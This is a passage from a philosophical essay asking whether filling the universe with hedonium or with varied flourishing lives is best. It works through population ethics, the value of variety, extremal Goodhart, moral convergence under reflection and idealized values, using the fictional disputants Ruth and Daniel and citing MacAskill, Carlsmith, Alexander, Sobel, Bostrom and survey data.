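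Many philosophers have tried to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Another encyclopedia entry, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), lists proposals such as giving less value to each additional person or appealing to equality and desert, and notes that they often have other counterintuitive results. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a proposal to subtract a critical level from each life's welfare. If the level is 5, a life at 10 counts for 5 and a life at 1 counts for −4. In the example, this raises the best intensity from 10 to about 16, so the lives are better, but the civilization still does best by making them all alike.

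### Beauty and knowledge without enjoyment

Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature apart from anyone's contemplation of it. Moore replied in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* that he did. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. He stipulated that nobody had ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, and that people with no greater good to pursue would have a duty to produce it.

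He didn't want to fill the universe with empty scenery. He thought that some effects on conscious beings always matter more than mere beauty, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it. But someone with these values might still have to choose empty scenery, depending on how many resources it takes to add people. Suppose an empty valley takes 1 unit of resources and is worth 1, and adding a visitor who loves it takes another 99 units and raises its value to 50. With 100 units, a civilization can make 100 empty valleys, worth 100 in total, or one valley with a visitor, worth 50. Someone with these values should make the empty valleys, even though she thinks each would be much better with a visitor.

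Unseen beauty would therefore be the best use of the universe if, on idealized values, it is good in itself, its value adds up, and producing it takes few enough resources. Some environmentalists might reach a similar future without maximizing anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the view that the only good outcome is to keep most of the accessible universe as a permanent nature preserve. Ruth agrees with Sidgwick and gives both of Moore's worlds a 0. She suspects that people prefer the beautiful world because they can't imagine it without, in effect, looking at it.

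Sidgwick treated knowledge in the same way, although he granted that someone may care about its growth without caring whose minds contain it. A person who wants to maximize knowledge for its own sake has to decide how to count it. If she counts knowers, she may end up with endless copies of a small mind that knows a few easy truths. If she counts truths, copies add nothing, and she gets one enormous archive that endlessly adds trivial facts, such as further digits of pi and the number of grains of sand on each beach. If she counts only important truths, a civilization may run out of them.

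Ruth scores all of these futures at 0 if nobody enjoys knowing anything. She objects to their contents but doesn't mind the repetition. Daniel has complained about both hedonium's contents and its repetition, so a tile that contains everything on his list is a better test of his values.

### The most efficient arrangement

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an argument that applies to any such list. It concerns linear views, on which the value a civilization can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. They claim that these views, and no others, treat large enough regions of space and time as independent, so that what a region contributes depends only on what is inside it. If a civilization divides its resources into N equal regions,

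value of the universe = v(region 1) + v(region 2) + … + v(region N),

where v measures the value of a region's contents. Let A be the arrangement with the highest v. If any region contains something worth less, replacing it with A raises the total and doesn't change the value of the other regions. The best universe therefore has A in every region. Two different arrangements could tie for first place, but MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks an exact tie unlikely.

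For Ruth, A is hedonium, but the argument doesn't depend on hedonism. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the most efficient arrangement could be a simple moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or something as large as a planet and its history over whole epochs. Each region only has to be big enough to include everything its contents depend on. If neighbouring planets need each other's trade, for example, the region has to include both.

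Daniel decided earlier that the goods on his list multiply within a group of people who share their lives, and that the groups' values add together. His best arrangement will be large, since it needs friends, libraries, failed expeditions and time for people to learn from them. Suppose it is a planet worth 100, and the next best planet, with different languages and music, is worth 99. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. With one planet per galaxy, for simplicity, repeating the best planet gives a total of 2 trillion, while using each design in half the galaxies gives 1.99 trillion. By his own scores, Daniel should build the same planet 20 billion times, with the same people living the same lives on each one.

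Daniel might accept a universe filled with copies of an improved Earth. A reader commenting on MacAskill's work thinks such a universe wouldn't be obviously worse than a more varied one. Everyone would have neighbours unlike themselves, and nobody would meet their double. If Daniel agrees, he doesn't object to repetition itself and only wants the repeated unit to be larger.

He might also hope to avoid exact repetition while losing little value, as in the example, where using both designs loses half a percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect varied uses of resources to lose much more, because they think a few uses are far better than almost all the others. As evidence, they quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they suspect him of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents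 rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Both are weak evidence about the value of whole planets. Even if the best arrangements are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, there could be billions of them with nearly the same value. Many would be trivial variants, such as a planet where the baker has a different birthmark, and nobody knows how much Daniel would lose by insisting on deeper differences.

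MacAskill argues that people with a linear view would want a future optimized for something very specific even if they had another reason not to tile the universe. They might have such a reason if they aimed for a chance of creating infinite value, or for bargains with civilizations they can never contact, because each extra galaxy might then add less value than the one before.

Giving up linear views isn't enough to avoid repetition. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, argues that almost every prominent theory of population ethics favours repetition. If three very different people have lives worth 10, 9 and 8, raising the second and third lives to 10 without making them any less distinctive improves the world, since two people gain and nobody loses. On most theories, the improved world is exactly as good as one with three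 exact copies of the first person, because both have three lives worth 10. On these theories, the three copies are therefore better than the three original people. The argument covers theories based on averages or equality as well as totals, because the copies have a higher average than the original people and are perfectly equal.

### Variety across the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill include a future that consists almost wholly of identical lives, each optimized individually, among the ways a future could go badly wrong. They write that it could lose almost all its value if diversity matters. Nobody living there could find this flaw by examining any one life, because each is as good as a single life can be and the flaw is the lack of variety among them.

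Daniel can count it as a flaw only if he values diversity as a property of the whole universe. He then has to give up the view that each region's value depends only on its contents, because on that view a second planet identical to the first would be worth just as much.

Many people seem to value diversity in this way. *Population ethics and the value of variety* finds a group of ten different people more valuable than a group of ten identical people who are just as happy. It also suggests that people find it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one, but would be excited by a hundred that were equally good and interestingly different. Forethought adds that a great achievement, such as reaching the South Pole, seems worth more the first time than the thousandth.

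These judgments may partly reflect the usefulness of variety, which helps people explore and learn and protects them if they are wrong about what is valuable. Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for someone. He also asks readers to choose between a very long life full of different wonders and one that repeats its single best moment. He thinks most would choose variety even if they could never be bored, and he doubts that the boundaries between people are deep enough to make the choice different for a universe.

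Ruth also doubts that those boundaries are deep. But she never agreed that the varied life was better once boredom was ruled out, so the comparison won't persuade her. It gives Daniel more support, although he may notice that the person who chooses the varied life lives all of it, while nobody lives on all 20 billion planets.

Forethought's own theory roughly treats possible experiences as places on a map, with similar experiences close together. Each good experience adds value to its own place and to those nearby, but each place can hold only so much value. The simplest version has nine places in a three-by-three grid, each worth at most 1. Copies of one kind of experience can add value to at most six places, so a universe of copies is worth less than 6 however large it is, while a varied universe can approach 9. In the full theory, the map would have at least trillions of trillions of places,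 and copies of one experience would add value to almost none of them.

This map contains only experiences, so a hedonist could use it too. Whether only pleasure is good and whether regions are independent are separate questions, and the answers can be combined in four ways:

| | Regions count independently | Variety across the universe counts |
|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure is good | Hedonium | Many different kinds of bliss |
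| Several things are good | One rich planet, repeated | Many different civilizations |

### What variety costs

Suppose Daniel adopts a rule that counts the first planet of a given design in full, the second for half, the third for a third, and so on. He can build one more planet and must choose between a design worth 100 and a design worth 99. If nobody has built either, he should choose the first. But if a civilization in an unreachable galaxy has already built one planet of the first design, another would add only 50, so he should choose the second. People on a planet of the first design would live the same lives whether or not the distant planet existed, but under this rule their world's value, and whether Daniel should create it, depend on a galaxy that neither he nor they will ever see.

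Philosophers often make the same complaint about the past, since it seems odd for a decision about future people to depend on how the ancient Egyptians lived. Forethought replies that each experience affects only a tiny part of the map, so aliens and Egyptians won't matter unless their experiences were very similar to those of the future people. It also replies that copies can count almost in full until there are astronomically many of them, so in everyday decisions the theory works like ordinary addition. MacAskill thinks it would be natural to want something new if trillions of perfect replicas of Egypt had already existed.

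These replies work well for a hospice but are less reassuring for decisions about whole galaxies, where astronomical numbers of copies are at stake. The beings outside our control may also be very numerous. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) estimates the number of past animals that could matter on views of this general kind. It counts only mammals since the dinosaurs died out, treats them all as mice, and gives each one less weight because of its short life and small cortex. Even so, they outweigh the present human population by more than a thousand to one. On Forethought's theory, they would matter only where their experiences resembled ours, but an animal's enjoyment of a warm nest may be quite close to some of our simpler pleasures.

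An infinite universe makes the problem much worse. If it is random enough, every possible experience has already occurred infinitely many times, as one of MacAskill's readers objected, so nothing Daniel builds could add any value. Forethought considers using a number system with infinitely small quantities, in which one more good experience is still an infinitely small improvement. That would let Daniel rank his options, but it would be an odd defence of variety if the difference between hedonium and a thousand civilizations turned out to be infinitely small. He could avoid this by counting only the variety his own civilization creates, but he would then have to explain why a kind of music that aliens have played for a billion years still counts as new when humans first play it.

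If the theory compared whole lives, a nurse with time for one patient might have to choose a man whose life had been very unusual over a sicker woman whose life had been like many others. Partly for this reason, MacAskill prefers to compare experiences. But if repeated experiences of pain also count for less, adding more of a common kind of agony to a universe already full of it does almost no harm. Forethought considers the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Daniel already counts pain separately from the goods on his list, so he can let it add up without limit, but then enough mild pain would outweigh any amount of joy. *The Reified Referent* warns people who care more about preventing suffering that a civilization that prizes variety may widen the range of bad experiences as well as good ones.

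A civilization might also run out of variety. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that very similar lives are worth little more than identical ones. It adds that if possible lives can differ only within certain limits, a large enough population must contain two lives that are as similar as you like, just as two pins must nearly touch if you put enough of them on a finite board. The population needed might be far larger than the number of humans who could ever live, in which case the limit would never matter.

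Until it reached that limit, a civilization that wanted to cover the map would be maximizing again. It might make one planet of each kind, whether or not anyone wanted to live that way. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to this picture of variety and argues that variety is valuable because people discover for themselves what is worth caring about. A civilization that took this seriously would leave its planets to develop on their own and accept that some might turn out alike. A civilization trying to cover the map would be much harder to satisfy. MacAskill accepts that, on his theory, even a future of joyful and very different lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were recognizably human.

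## Would more reflection bring the two sides together?

Further thought might change both Ruth's and Daniel's views. Ruth trusts a short proof even though nearly everyone dislikes its conclusion, and Daniel hasn't fully explained why comfort matters so much in a dying patient and so little in a tile. Suppose they had a million years to think about hedonium, with all the evidence they wanted and every possible argument. They might come to agree, or each might only get better at defending the view they started with.

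In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more broadly whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, form an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to bring it about. That requires more than agreement. If Daniel came round to hedonism and hedonism were false, he and Ruth would both be wrong. If he came to believe in hedonism but still cared more about friendship, he would share Ruth's theory but still vote differently.

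Whether a change of belief would change Daniel's vote depends on what he wants. If he wants whatever is best and thinks that this includes friendship, an argument that he is wrong about friendship should change his aims. But he may simply want there to be friendship, and then he could accept the argument and still want it, as a father can accept that his daughter matters no more than other children and still help her first. Forethought suspects that most people are like the father, in that they like various things and want more of them.

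### Reasons to expect agreement

Human beings start out much alike. Ruth and Daniel have the same kind of nervous system, grew up with similar stories and enjoy most of the same things. Yudkowsky suggests that even a psychopath shares a moral outlook with other people if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them. By this test, Ruth and Daniel share an outlook if one of them, fully informed, would take a pill that instilled the other's values. But Daniel would take a pill that gave him Ruth's values only if he had already decided that friendship is good only as a source of pleasure, so we can't use the test to predict whether reflection would lead him to decide that.

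A reader of Carlsmith's work suspects that people's theories matter less than people think, and that they mostly use theories to justify what their intuitions already lead them to do. People disagree in surveys about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but he expects that they would act more alike if their jobs regularly required them to make that choice. Similarly, if Ruth had a galaxy to convert, she might look at the first finished tiles and revise her hedonism. Many people who call themselves hedonists would probably do the same. But Sinhababu expects hedonism to go on feeling wrong even if it is true, so he could say that Ruth had given up a true theory because it felt wrong.

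The same facts also apply to both of them, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Forethought describes two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Ruth and Daniel don't know how intense bliss can be, how simple a happy mind can be, or whether the best pleasures require other people. If they do, a tile of hedonium would have to include friends, and Daniel would like hedonium much more. Advanced AI could help to answer such questions and to catch errors in reasoning. Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because the human brain may be barely capable of philosophy. But a better philosopher who knew everything about a tile's circuits would still have to judge whether it matters that the tile has no friends.

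Over the past few centuries, many societies turned against slavery and toward democracy, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. If growing wisdom caused these changes, more wisdom might settle other disputes, but Forethought points out other possible causes. Industrial economies may favour liberal values, and people often adopt the opinions of those with power over them. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, when its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many reforms also succeeded because the people who stood to gain campaigned for them, but hedonium tiles don't exist yet and so can't campaign.

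Ruth may not see history as steady progress. According to Forethought, the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had kept having at least four children each. Someone who adds up happiness could count the switch to smaller families as an enormous loss. Daniel would probably count it as a gain in freedom, so they can't use history as neutral evidence of where reflection leads.

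Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would mean that Ruth and Daniel are trying to find the same answer. Two surveyors measuring a mountain from opposite sides can expect their figures to get closer as their instruments improve, because the mountain has only one height. Likewise, if there is one truth about the value of hedonium and people have some way of detecting it, at least one of Ruth and Daniel is wrong and could find out. Their similar upbringing would hardly matter, because beings with quite different bodies and histories should also come to agree. Realism is therefore a much stronger reason to expect convergence than human likeness is.

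### Why agreement about a hospice may not last

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander explains how people can agree for years without having the same values. He imagines a girl learning the word "happy". Her father points out a millionaire with a loving family and says the man must be happy, and her mother points out a prisoner in chronic pain and says he must be sad. Both examples fit the idea that happiness is satisfaction with one's life and the idea that it is good feeling. The girl may settle on either without noticing that there was a choice.

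Whether someone takes happiness to mean mainly life satisfaction or mainly positive emotion affects how she rates countries when the two differ. Alexander cites research in which Scandinavians rated their lives highest on a scale from 0 to 10, while Latin Americans reported the most positive emotion. Someone who thinks mainly of satisfaction might score Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while someone who thinks mainly of emotion might score Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might give the same answers to 99.9 percent of such questions and never realize that they meant slightly different things.

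Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends singing songs of praise forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the two moralities to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the map. In ten years of votes at the hospice, Ruth and Daniel faced only questions on which their moralities agree.

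Forethought makes a similar point about reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may be very far apart if they walk a hundred miles. Most people have done very little moral reflection, so how close their views are now is weak evidence of how close they would be after a million years of it.

### Extremal Goodhart

There are two statistical explanations of how similar values can produce different favourite futures, and only one of them makes the difference large. Alexander starts with the milder one. Grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. If the two measures have a correlation of r and follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, then people who are z standard deviations above average in grip will on average be

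r × z

standard deviations above average in arm strength. With a correlation of 0.9, people whose grip is 4 standard deviations above average have arms that are typically 3.6 above it. Someone who picked a team for grip alone would still get very strong arms. If Ruth's and Daniel's values were related like this across all possible futures, Daniel would think hedonium a little worse than the best.

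Alexander admits that the comparison with strength breaks down here. A religious believer regards a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not as second best. Only a failure of the correlation itself could explain a gap that wide.

Carlsmith discusses an argument of this kind under the name "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximize it. In the extremal version, two measures are correlated among ordinary options, but the correlation disappears when someone searches a far larger range for the option that scores highest on one of them. That option may score no higher on the other measure, on average, than a random arrangement of matter, which most people consider worthless.

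A hospice budget shows how this can happen. Suppose the hospice has 100 units of money. Each unit that it spends on visits, music and outings produces one unit of pleasure and one of friendship, and money left in the bank produces neither. Ruth counts pleasure and Daniel counts friendship, and they rank every possible budget in the same order. Then a supplier offers a device that turns each unit of money into 1,000 units of pleasure and no friendship. If the hospice spends its whole budget, it now has these options among others:

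| Spent on the device | Pleasure | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,099 | 99 |
| 50 | 50,050 | 50 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0 |

As the hospice spends more on the device, Ruth thinks the result gets better and Daniel thinks it gets worse, though neither has changed their values. The old options produced both pleasure and friendship, but the device separates them.

Carlsmith doesn't think the general argument is conclusive, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation fails. The researcher Katja Grace has objected that one could call human faces "fragile" for similar reasons, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet programs that learn to generate pictures of faces make small errors everywhere and almost never leave out the nose. If people's values differ mostly in small ways like these, a future designed for one person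 might suit many others.

That is a good reason for optimism about Daniel and a fellow pluralist who cares slightly more about knowledge. It doesn't help with Ruth, because from Daniel's point of view her values lack whole features of the face. But extremal Goodhart explains only what happens when people maximize the values they already have. It shows why a difference no one would notice at the hospice could determine what happens to a galaxy, but it doesn't show that the difference would survive a million years of reflection.

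### People who already want such futures

Yudkowsky counts a future that replays a single perfect experience forever among those that have lost nearly all their value. Carlsmith observes that some people, including friends of his, are content with futures of this kind, or with one in which everyone lives in an experience machine. If they would still endorse these futures after reflection, they and Yudkowsky are in much the same position toward each other as either is toward a machine whose only goal is making paperclips.

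Carlsmith thinks a universe of bliss would be worth sacrificing a lot for if the alternative were paperclips. He asks what justifies the hope that, after more reflection, his friends and Yudkowsky would agree about boredom and contact with reality. They might, but he calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Nobody has shown that they would keep disagreeing, either. When a reader pressed him on how far people's reflection would diverge, Carlsmith called it an empirical question and guessed that people's conclusions depend a fair amount on their starting points.

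Hedonists could also end up disagreeing with one another. Following a suggestion of Shulman's, Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who reflect and split into many groups, each with a slightly different conception of the best pleasure. One group wants "hedonium-1", another "hedonium-2", and so on. Forethought calls the choices that would divide them "free parameters", meaning details that a moral theory leaves open. Two people who both accept classical utilitarianism could still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, out of a vast range that includes many unlike anything a human has felt.

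How badly this would divide them depends on how sharply value drops from one conception to the next. Suppose Ruth's friend Leah is also a hedonist, but Ruth prefers serene bliss and Leah prefers exultant bliss. Each might score the other's universe at 0.95. Suppose instead that they disagree about what pleasure is. Ruth thinks it is a felt glow, and Leah thinks an experience is pleasant whenever its subject wants it to continue. The most efficient tile by Leah's standard might be a tiny circuit that wants its experience to continue but feels no glow. Ruth would then score Leah's universe close to 0, just as Daniel scores Ruth's. Ruth and Leah would never have noticed this disagreement at the hospice, because patients there who feel the glow also want it to continue.

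Carlsmith's other example is the difference between classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and write for the same online communities. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would aim for a universe of bliss, while a negative utilitarian would be satisfied with an empty one.

If every small difference in values were this serious, a person would have to fear changing at all. Carlsmith points out that reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might alter someone's values slightly, and by this reasoning their later self would ruin the future by their earlier self's standards. He doesn't hold this view and recognizes that it is unappealing. Most people trust themselves to choose well next year, which suggests that they don't think value is that fragile.

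One of Carlsmith's readers is more hopeful, suggesting that part of what one person wants may be for other people to get what they want, and that people whose values include each other's in this way have less reason to diverge. This might well keep Daniel close to other pluralists, because respect for what people want is easy to add to a list like his. But a consistent hedonist values Daniel's getting what he wants only for the pleasure it gives him, so reflection could lead Ruth to stop caring for its own sake about whether he gets it.

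### The bliss machine

Carlsmith, again crediting Shulman, describes a case in which one person faces the dispute between Ruth and Daniel within his own values. Suppose a machine induces bliss, and people who spend time in it routinely come to see that time as the highest good because the machine sends very strong reward signals to their brains. Daniel, who now puts friendship and knowledge first, learns that the same thing would happen to him. To find out what his idealized values are, he has to decide whether his idealization should include time in the machine.

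Ruth thinks more reflection should bring them together, because Daniel has never felt such bliss, and someone who has tried only one of two things is in a poor position to compare them. Daniel replies that people who try heroin also tend to rank it highly, and nobody thinks they have discovered something about value. He thinks he would come out of the machine with an addiction and be glad of it only because he was addicted.

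Calling the change an addiction doesn't settle the matter. Many drugs make their users ill and desperate, but the machine might not make its users either. Its signals are stronger than those people get from travel, good food or romantic love, but Carlsmith stipulates that they are not different in kind. If a strong reward discredits the value it produces, it may also discredit Daniel's love for his wife.

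More information wouldn't settle the disagreement either. Daniel and Ruth could both know exactly how the machine works, how Daniel would rank bliss afterwards, and how he would rank it if he never went in, and still disagree about which ranking to trust. Daniel's endorsing bliss afterwards wouldn't settle this, because both insight and addiction would lead him to endorse it. Carlsmith makes the same point with a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this still has to decide whether reading it would be a discovery or a kind of brainwashing.

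Daniel may be unable to learn what the bliss is like without feeling it. If so, and if feeling it changes what he cares about, he can't learn what it's like and then judge it by his old values.

Carlsmith also considers a test for telling persuasion from manipulation. A process is suspect if it would have convinced someone of anything. The machine seems to fail this test. If it had delivered the same reward whenever Daniel looked at a brick, he might have come to love bricks. But people form many of their deepest attachments in a similar way. A woman who loves her home town would probably have loved another town if she had grown up there, and few people would call her love brainwashing.

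### Why the order of experiences may matter

Even if Daniel tries everything before he decides, to be fair to both sides, his decision may depend on the order. For example, it may matter whether he spends a year in the machine before or after a year looking after a close friend through a long illness. Carlsmith thinks order could also matter for someone who eventually learned every fact and read every book.

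To illustrate with a toy model, suppose that whichever experience comes first has its full effect on Daniel: a year of bliss would strengthen his attachment to bliss by 8, and a year of caring for his friend would strengthen his attachment to friendship by 6. Whichever comes second has only half the effect it would have had coming first, because he has already partly made up his mind.

| First year | Attachment to bliss | Attachment to friendship |
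|---|---|---|
| In the machine | 8 | 3 |
| With his friend | 4 | 6 |

Daniel has the same two kinds of year in either order, but he ends up preferring bliss if he starts with the machine and friendship if he starts with his friend. Averaging the two orders gives bliss 6 and friendship 4.5, though he would need a reason to average them rather than, say, give more weight to the order in which his earlier values had longer to develop.

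Perhaps Daniel could use his own wishes to decide how he should be idealized. Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is based partly on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Daniel wishes to be someone who keeps his friends, so on this approach he could leave the machine out of his idealization. Carlsmith objects that this gives unique authority to a person's present wishes about how to reflect. Those wishes could also be mistaken. A zealot might want to reflect only in ways that protect his creed, and most people would call that a mistake.

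If Daniel instead asks which procedure he would choose after going through it, he gets more than one answer, because he would approve of his choice whether he had used the machine or stayed out. He could appoint ten copies of himself to check each step for a thousand years, but then he might wonder whether he should have appointed a hundred copies to check the ten.

Carlsmith allows that all these possible selves might agree, or at least agree on enough. For example, hardly any of them will want to eat as many bricks as possible. Ruth's and Daniel's possible selves would probably also agree that dolorium is terrible. But hedonium is one of the cases the versions of Daniel disagree about most, so their agreement about bricks doesn't help him judge it.

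### What justifies idealizing at all

The bliss machine raises the more basic question of why anyone should care what an improved version of Daniel would want. The philosopher David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to care, and Sobel (2009) responds to him in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Subjectivists hold that Daniel's desiring a thing in the right way makes it good for him, rather than just indicating that it is.

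Sobel reports that Enoch compares desires to a watch. A man who wants to know the time has good reason to charge his watch's batteries, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and he would have no such reason. Similarly, realists can improve Daniel's desires to detect value better, but on a subjectivist view there is nothing for them to detect. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealize to get the answers they already think are right.

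Sobel replies that nobody who wanted to rig the results would choose this method, because it is so hard to tell what a fully informed person would want. He also gives a reason for idealizing that subjectivists can accept. Desires often rest on false ideas of what things would be like. A man who would love pineapple may have no desire to eat it because he has never tasted any. Correcting his idea of pineapple doesn't require appealing to any value it has independently of him.

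Sobel compares idealization to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream flavour. The testers clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first. They can do this without having a winner in mind or assuming that one flavour is objectively best.

This is a good answer to Enoch, and it gives Ruth a reason to include the bliss machine in Daniel's idealization, since he ought to know what bliss is like before he turns it down. But tasting vanilla doesn't usually change the taster much, whereas the machine might change what Daniel cares about as well as give him an accurate idea of bliss. Sobel's reason supports only giving him the accurate idea. The testers could erase Daniel's memory of the bliss before his year with his friend. He would then approach each year fresh, but he would never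 know both well enough to compare them.

Sobel's test also forbids choosing what to include based on the result. If Daniel leaves out the machine only because he knows it would turn him into a hedonist, he is doing what Enoch accuses subjectivists of doing, and so is Ruth if she includes it for that reason. They would have to agree on the rules of the test before they knew whose view it would favor, but they already know.

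Carlsmith, who has been sympathetic to subjectivism, concludes that at some point a person simply has to choose which possible self to listen to. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend would be free to reject that self. Daniel could likewise reject the self who came out of the machine. But a hedonist could just as freely embrace that self, and on this view neither is necessarily making a mistake.

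### What a realist can say

A realist can say that one of them is mistaken, even if both are content. If hedonism is true, Daniel learns from the machine about something he had been missing. Otherwise, the machine damages his judgment, and his later confidence is a result of that damage. If the order of the experiences affects his conclusion, that effect is an error to correct for, like the toothpaste, and Daniel can sensibly ask which order is more likely to lead him to the truth. A realist can also answer Enoch's challenge easily, because there is something for better desires to detect.

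Even if realism is true, Daniel can't tell from that which case he is in, and he would feel equally sure either way. To find out whether the machine improves moral judgment, he would need to test it on moral questions whose answers he already knew. He can't use the value of intense bliss for this, because that is the question he is trying to answer.

Forethought suggests comparing the two positions, without settling whether realism is true, by asking whether aliens and artificial minds would reach the same moral views as humans, or whether only beings who start out alike would agree. If very different minds all concluded that hedonium was the best future, this would be strong evidence for hedonism, unless they had all used the same bliss-inducing machine. If only humans reached that conclusion, their shared biology might explain why they agreed.

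Even if moral realism is true and people discover the moral truth, they may not act on it. Forethought argues that the correct moral view would probably seem strange or even alien to most people. Some philosophers think that believing an act is right always gives a person some motive to do it. If so, people who don't want that motive may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people could accept the truth and remain unmoved. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of reflection he would want to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

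Very wise advisers might be unable to explain why he should do otherwise. Forethought compares their task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but he lacks the concepts to understand why. If Ruth and Daniel each grew a mind like that, the two minds might agree perfectly, but their conclusion might appal both Ruth and Daniel as they are now.

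Realism makes it more likely that people would come to believe the same thing, but it may widen the gap between what they believe and what they want. On a subjectivist view the gap is smaller, because what is good relative to Daniel depends on his own attitudes, but something different may be good relative to Ruth. For a hedonist such as Rawlette, who thinks goodness is a quality that anyone can feel, even the free parameters have correct values. Forethought compares the hope that different people will settle on the same ideal experience without such a fact to the hope that they will pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

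### What philosophers think now

Professional philosophers have thought about questions of value for longer than most people, though no one has observed the results of a million years of reflection. For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. About 967 gave a view on what makes a life go well, and 1,641 said whether they would enter the experience machine.

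| Question | Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is well-being? | An objective list of goods | 53.2% | 514 |
| | Satisfied desires | 18.6% | 180 |
| | Pleasure or experience | 12.7% | 123 |
| | Other | 20.1% | 194 |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No | 76.9% | 1,262 |
| | Yes | 13.3% | 219 |
| | Other | 9.7% | 160 |

The figures include people who only lean toward an answer. The shares for well-being add up to more than 100 percent because respondents could choose more than one answer.

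Daniel's view is more common among philosophers than Ruth's, but the survey didn't ask about hedonium, and its answers don't show what philosophers would think of it. The well-being question was about what is good for a person, and few tiles of hedonium would be people. Someone who accepts a list of goods could include pleasure, add the goods up, and rate hedonium very highly, and a hedonist could refuse the experience machine for the sake of his children.

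The respondents are not a random sample of humanity, or even of philosophers. Only a sixth of them, chosen at random, had to answer the question about well-being, and most of the answers came from people who volunteered for extra questions. More than half of all respondents worked in the United States, and about four in five identified with the analytic tradition. A group with similar training could reach a consensus because of that training, and it could also be divided while it still had many arguments left to consider.

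Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers 30 of the same questions in 2009 and 2020. Among people who answered both surveys, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points, though a small net change can hide individuals who switched in opposite directions. The two questions in the table were new in 2020, so the surveys can't show how opinion on them had changed. Where opinion in a department shifted more than the opinions of its long-standing members, Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference to younger colleagues. A profession's views can therefore change because new people join it, even if nobody has reconsidered.

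In the same survey, 62.1 percent of the 1,718 philosophers who answered a question about moral realism accepted or leaned toward it. Many of them therefore think there is a moral truth to converge on. But Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't offer their results as a guide to which views are true. Eleven years is also a short time to reflect, and every respondent did so with an ordinary human brain. None of them has felt pleasure as intense as a tile's might be, and Shulman thought people needed that experience before they could compare bliss fairly with anything else.

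## Could both sides get most of what they want?

Ruth and Daniel may not have to agree about hedonium if the universe is big enough to divide between them. Bostrom proposes such a division in *Superintelligence*. He imagines a machine that tries to do whatever is morally right and concludes that it should turn the accessible universe into hedonium. To avoid sacrificing everyone alive, he suggests keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could thrive for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, so the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms".

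Häggström objects in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* that the fraction is irrelevant. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. It might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones as hedonium. He compares the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doubts Bostrom's claim that it is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

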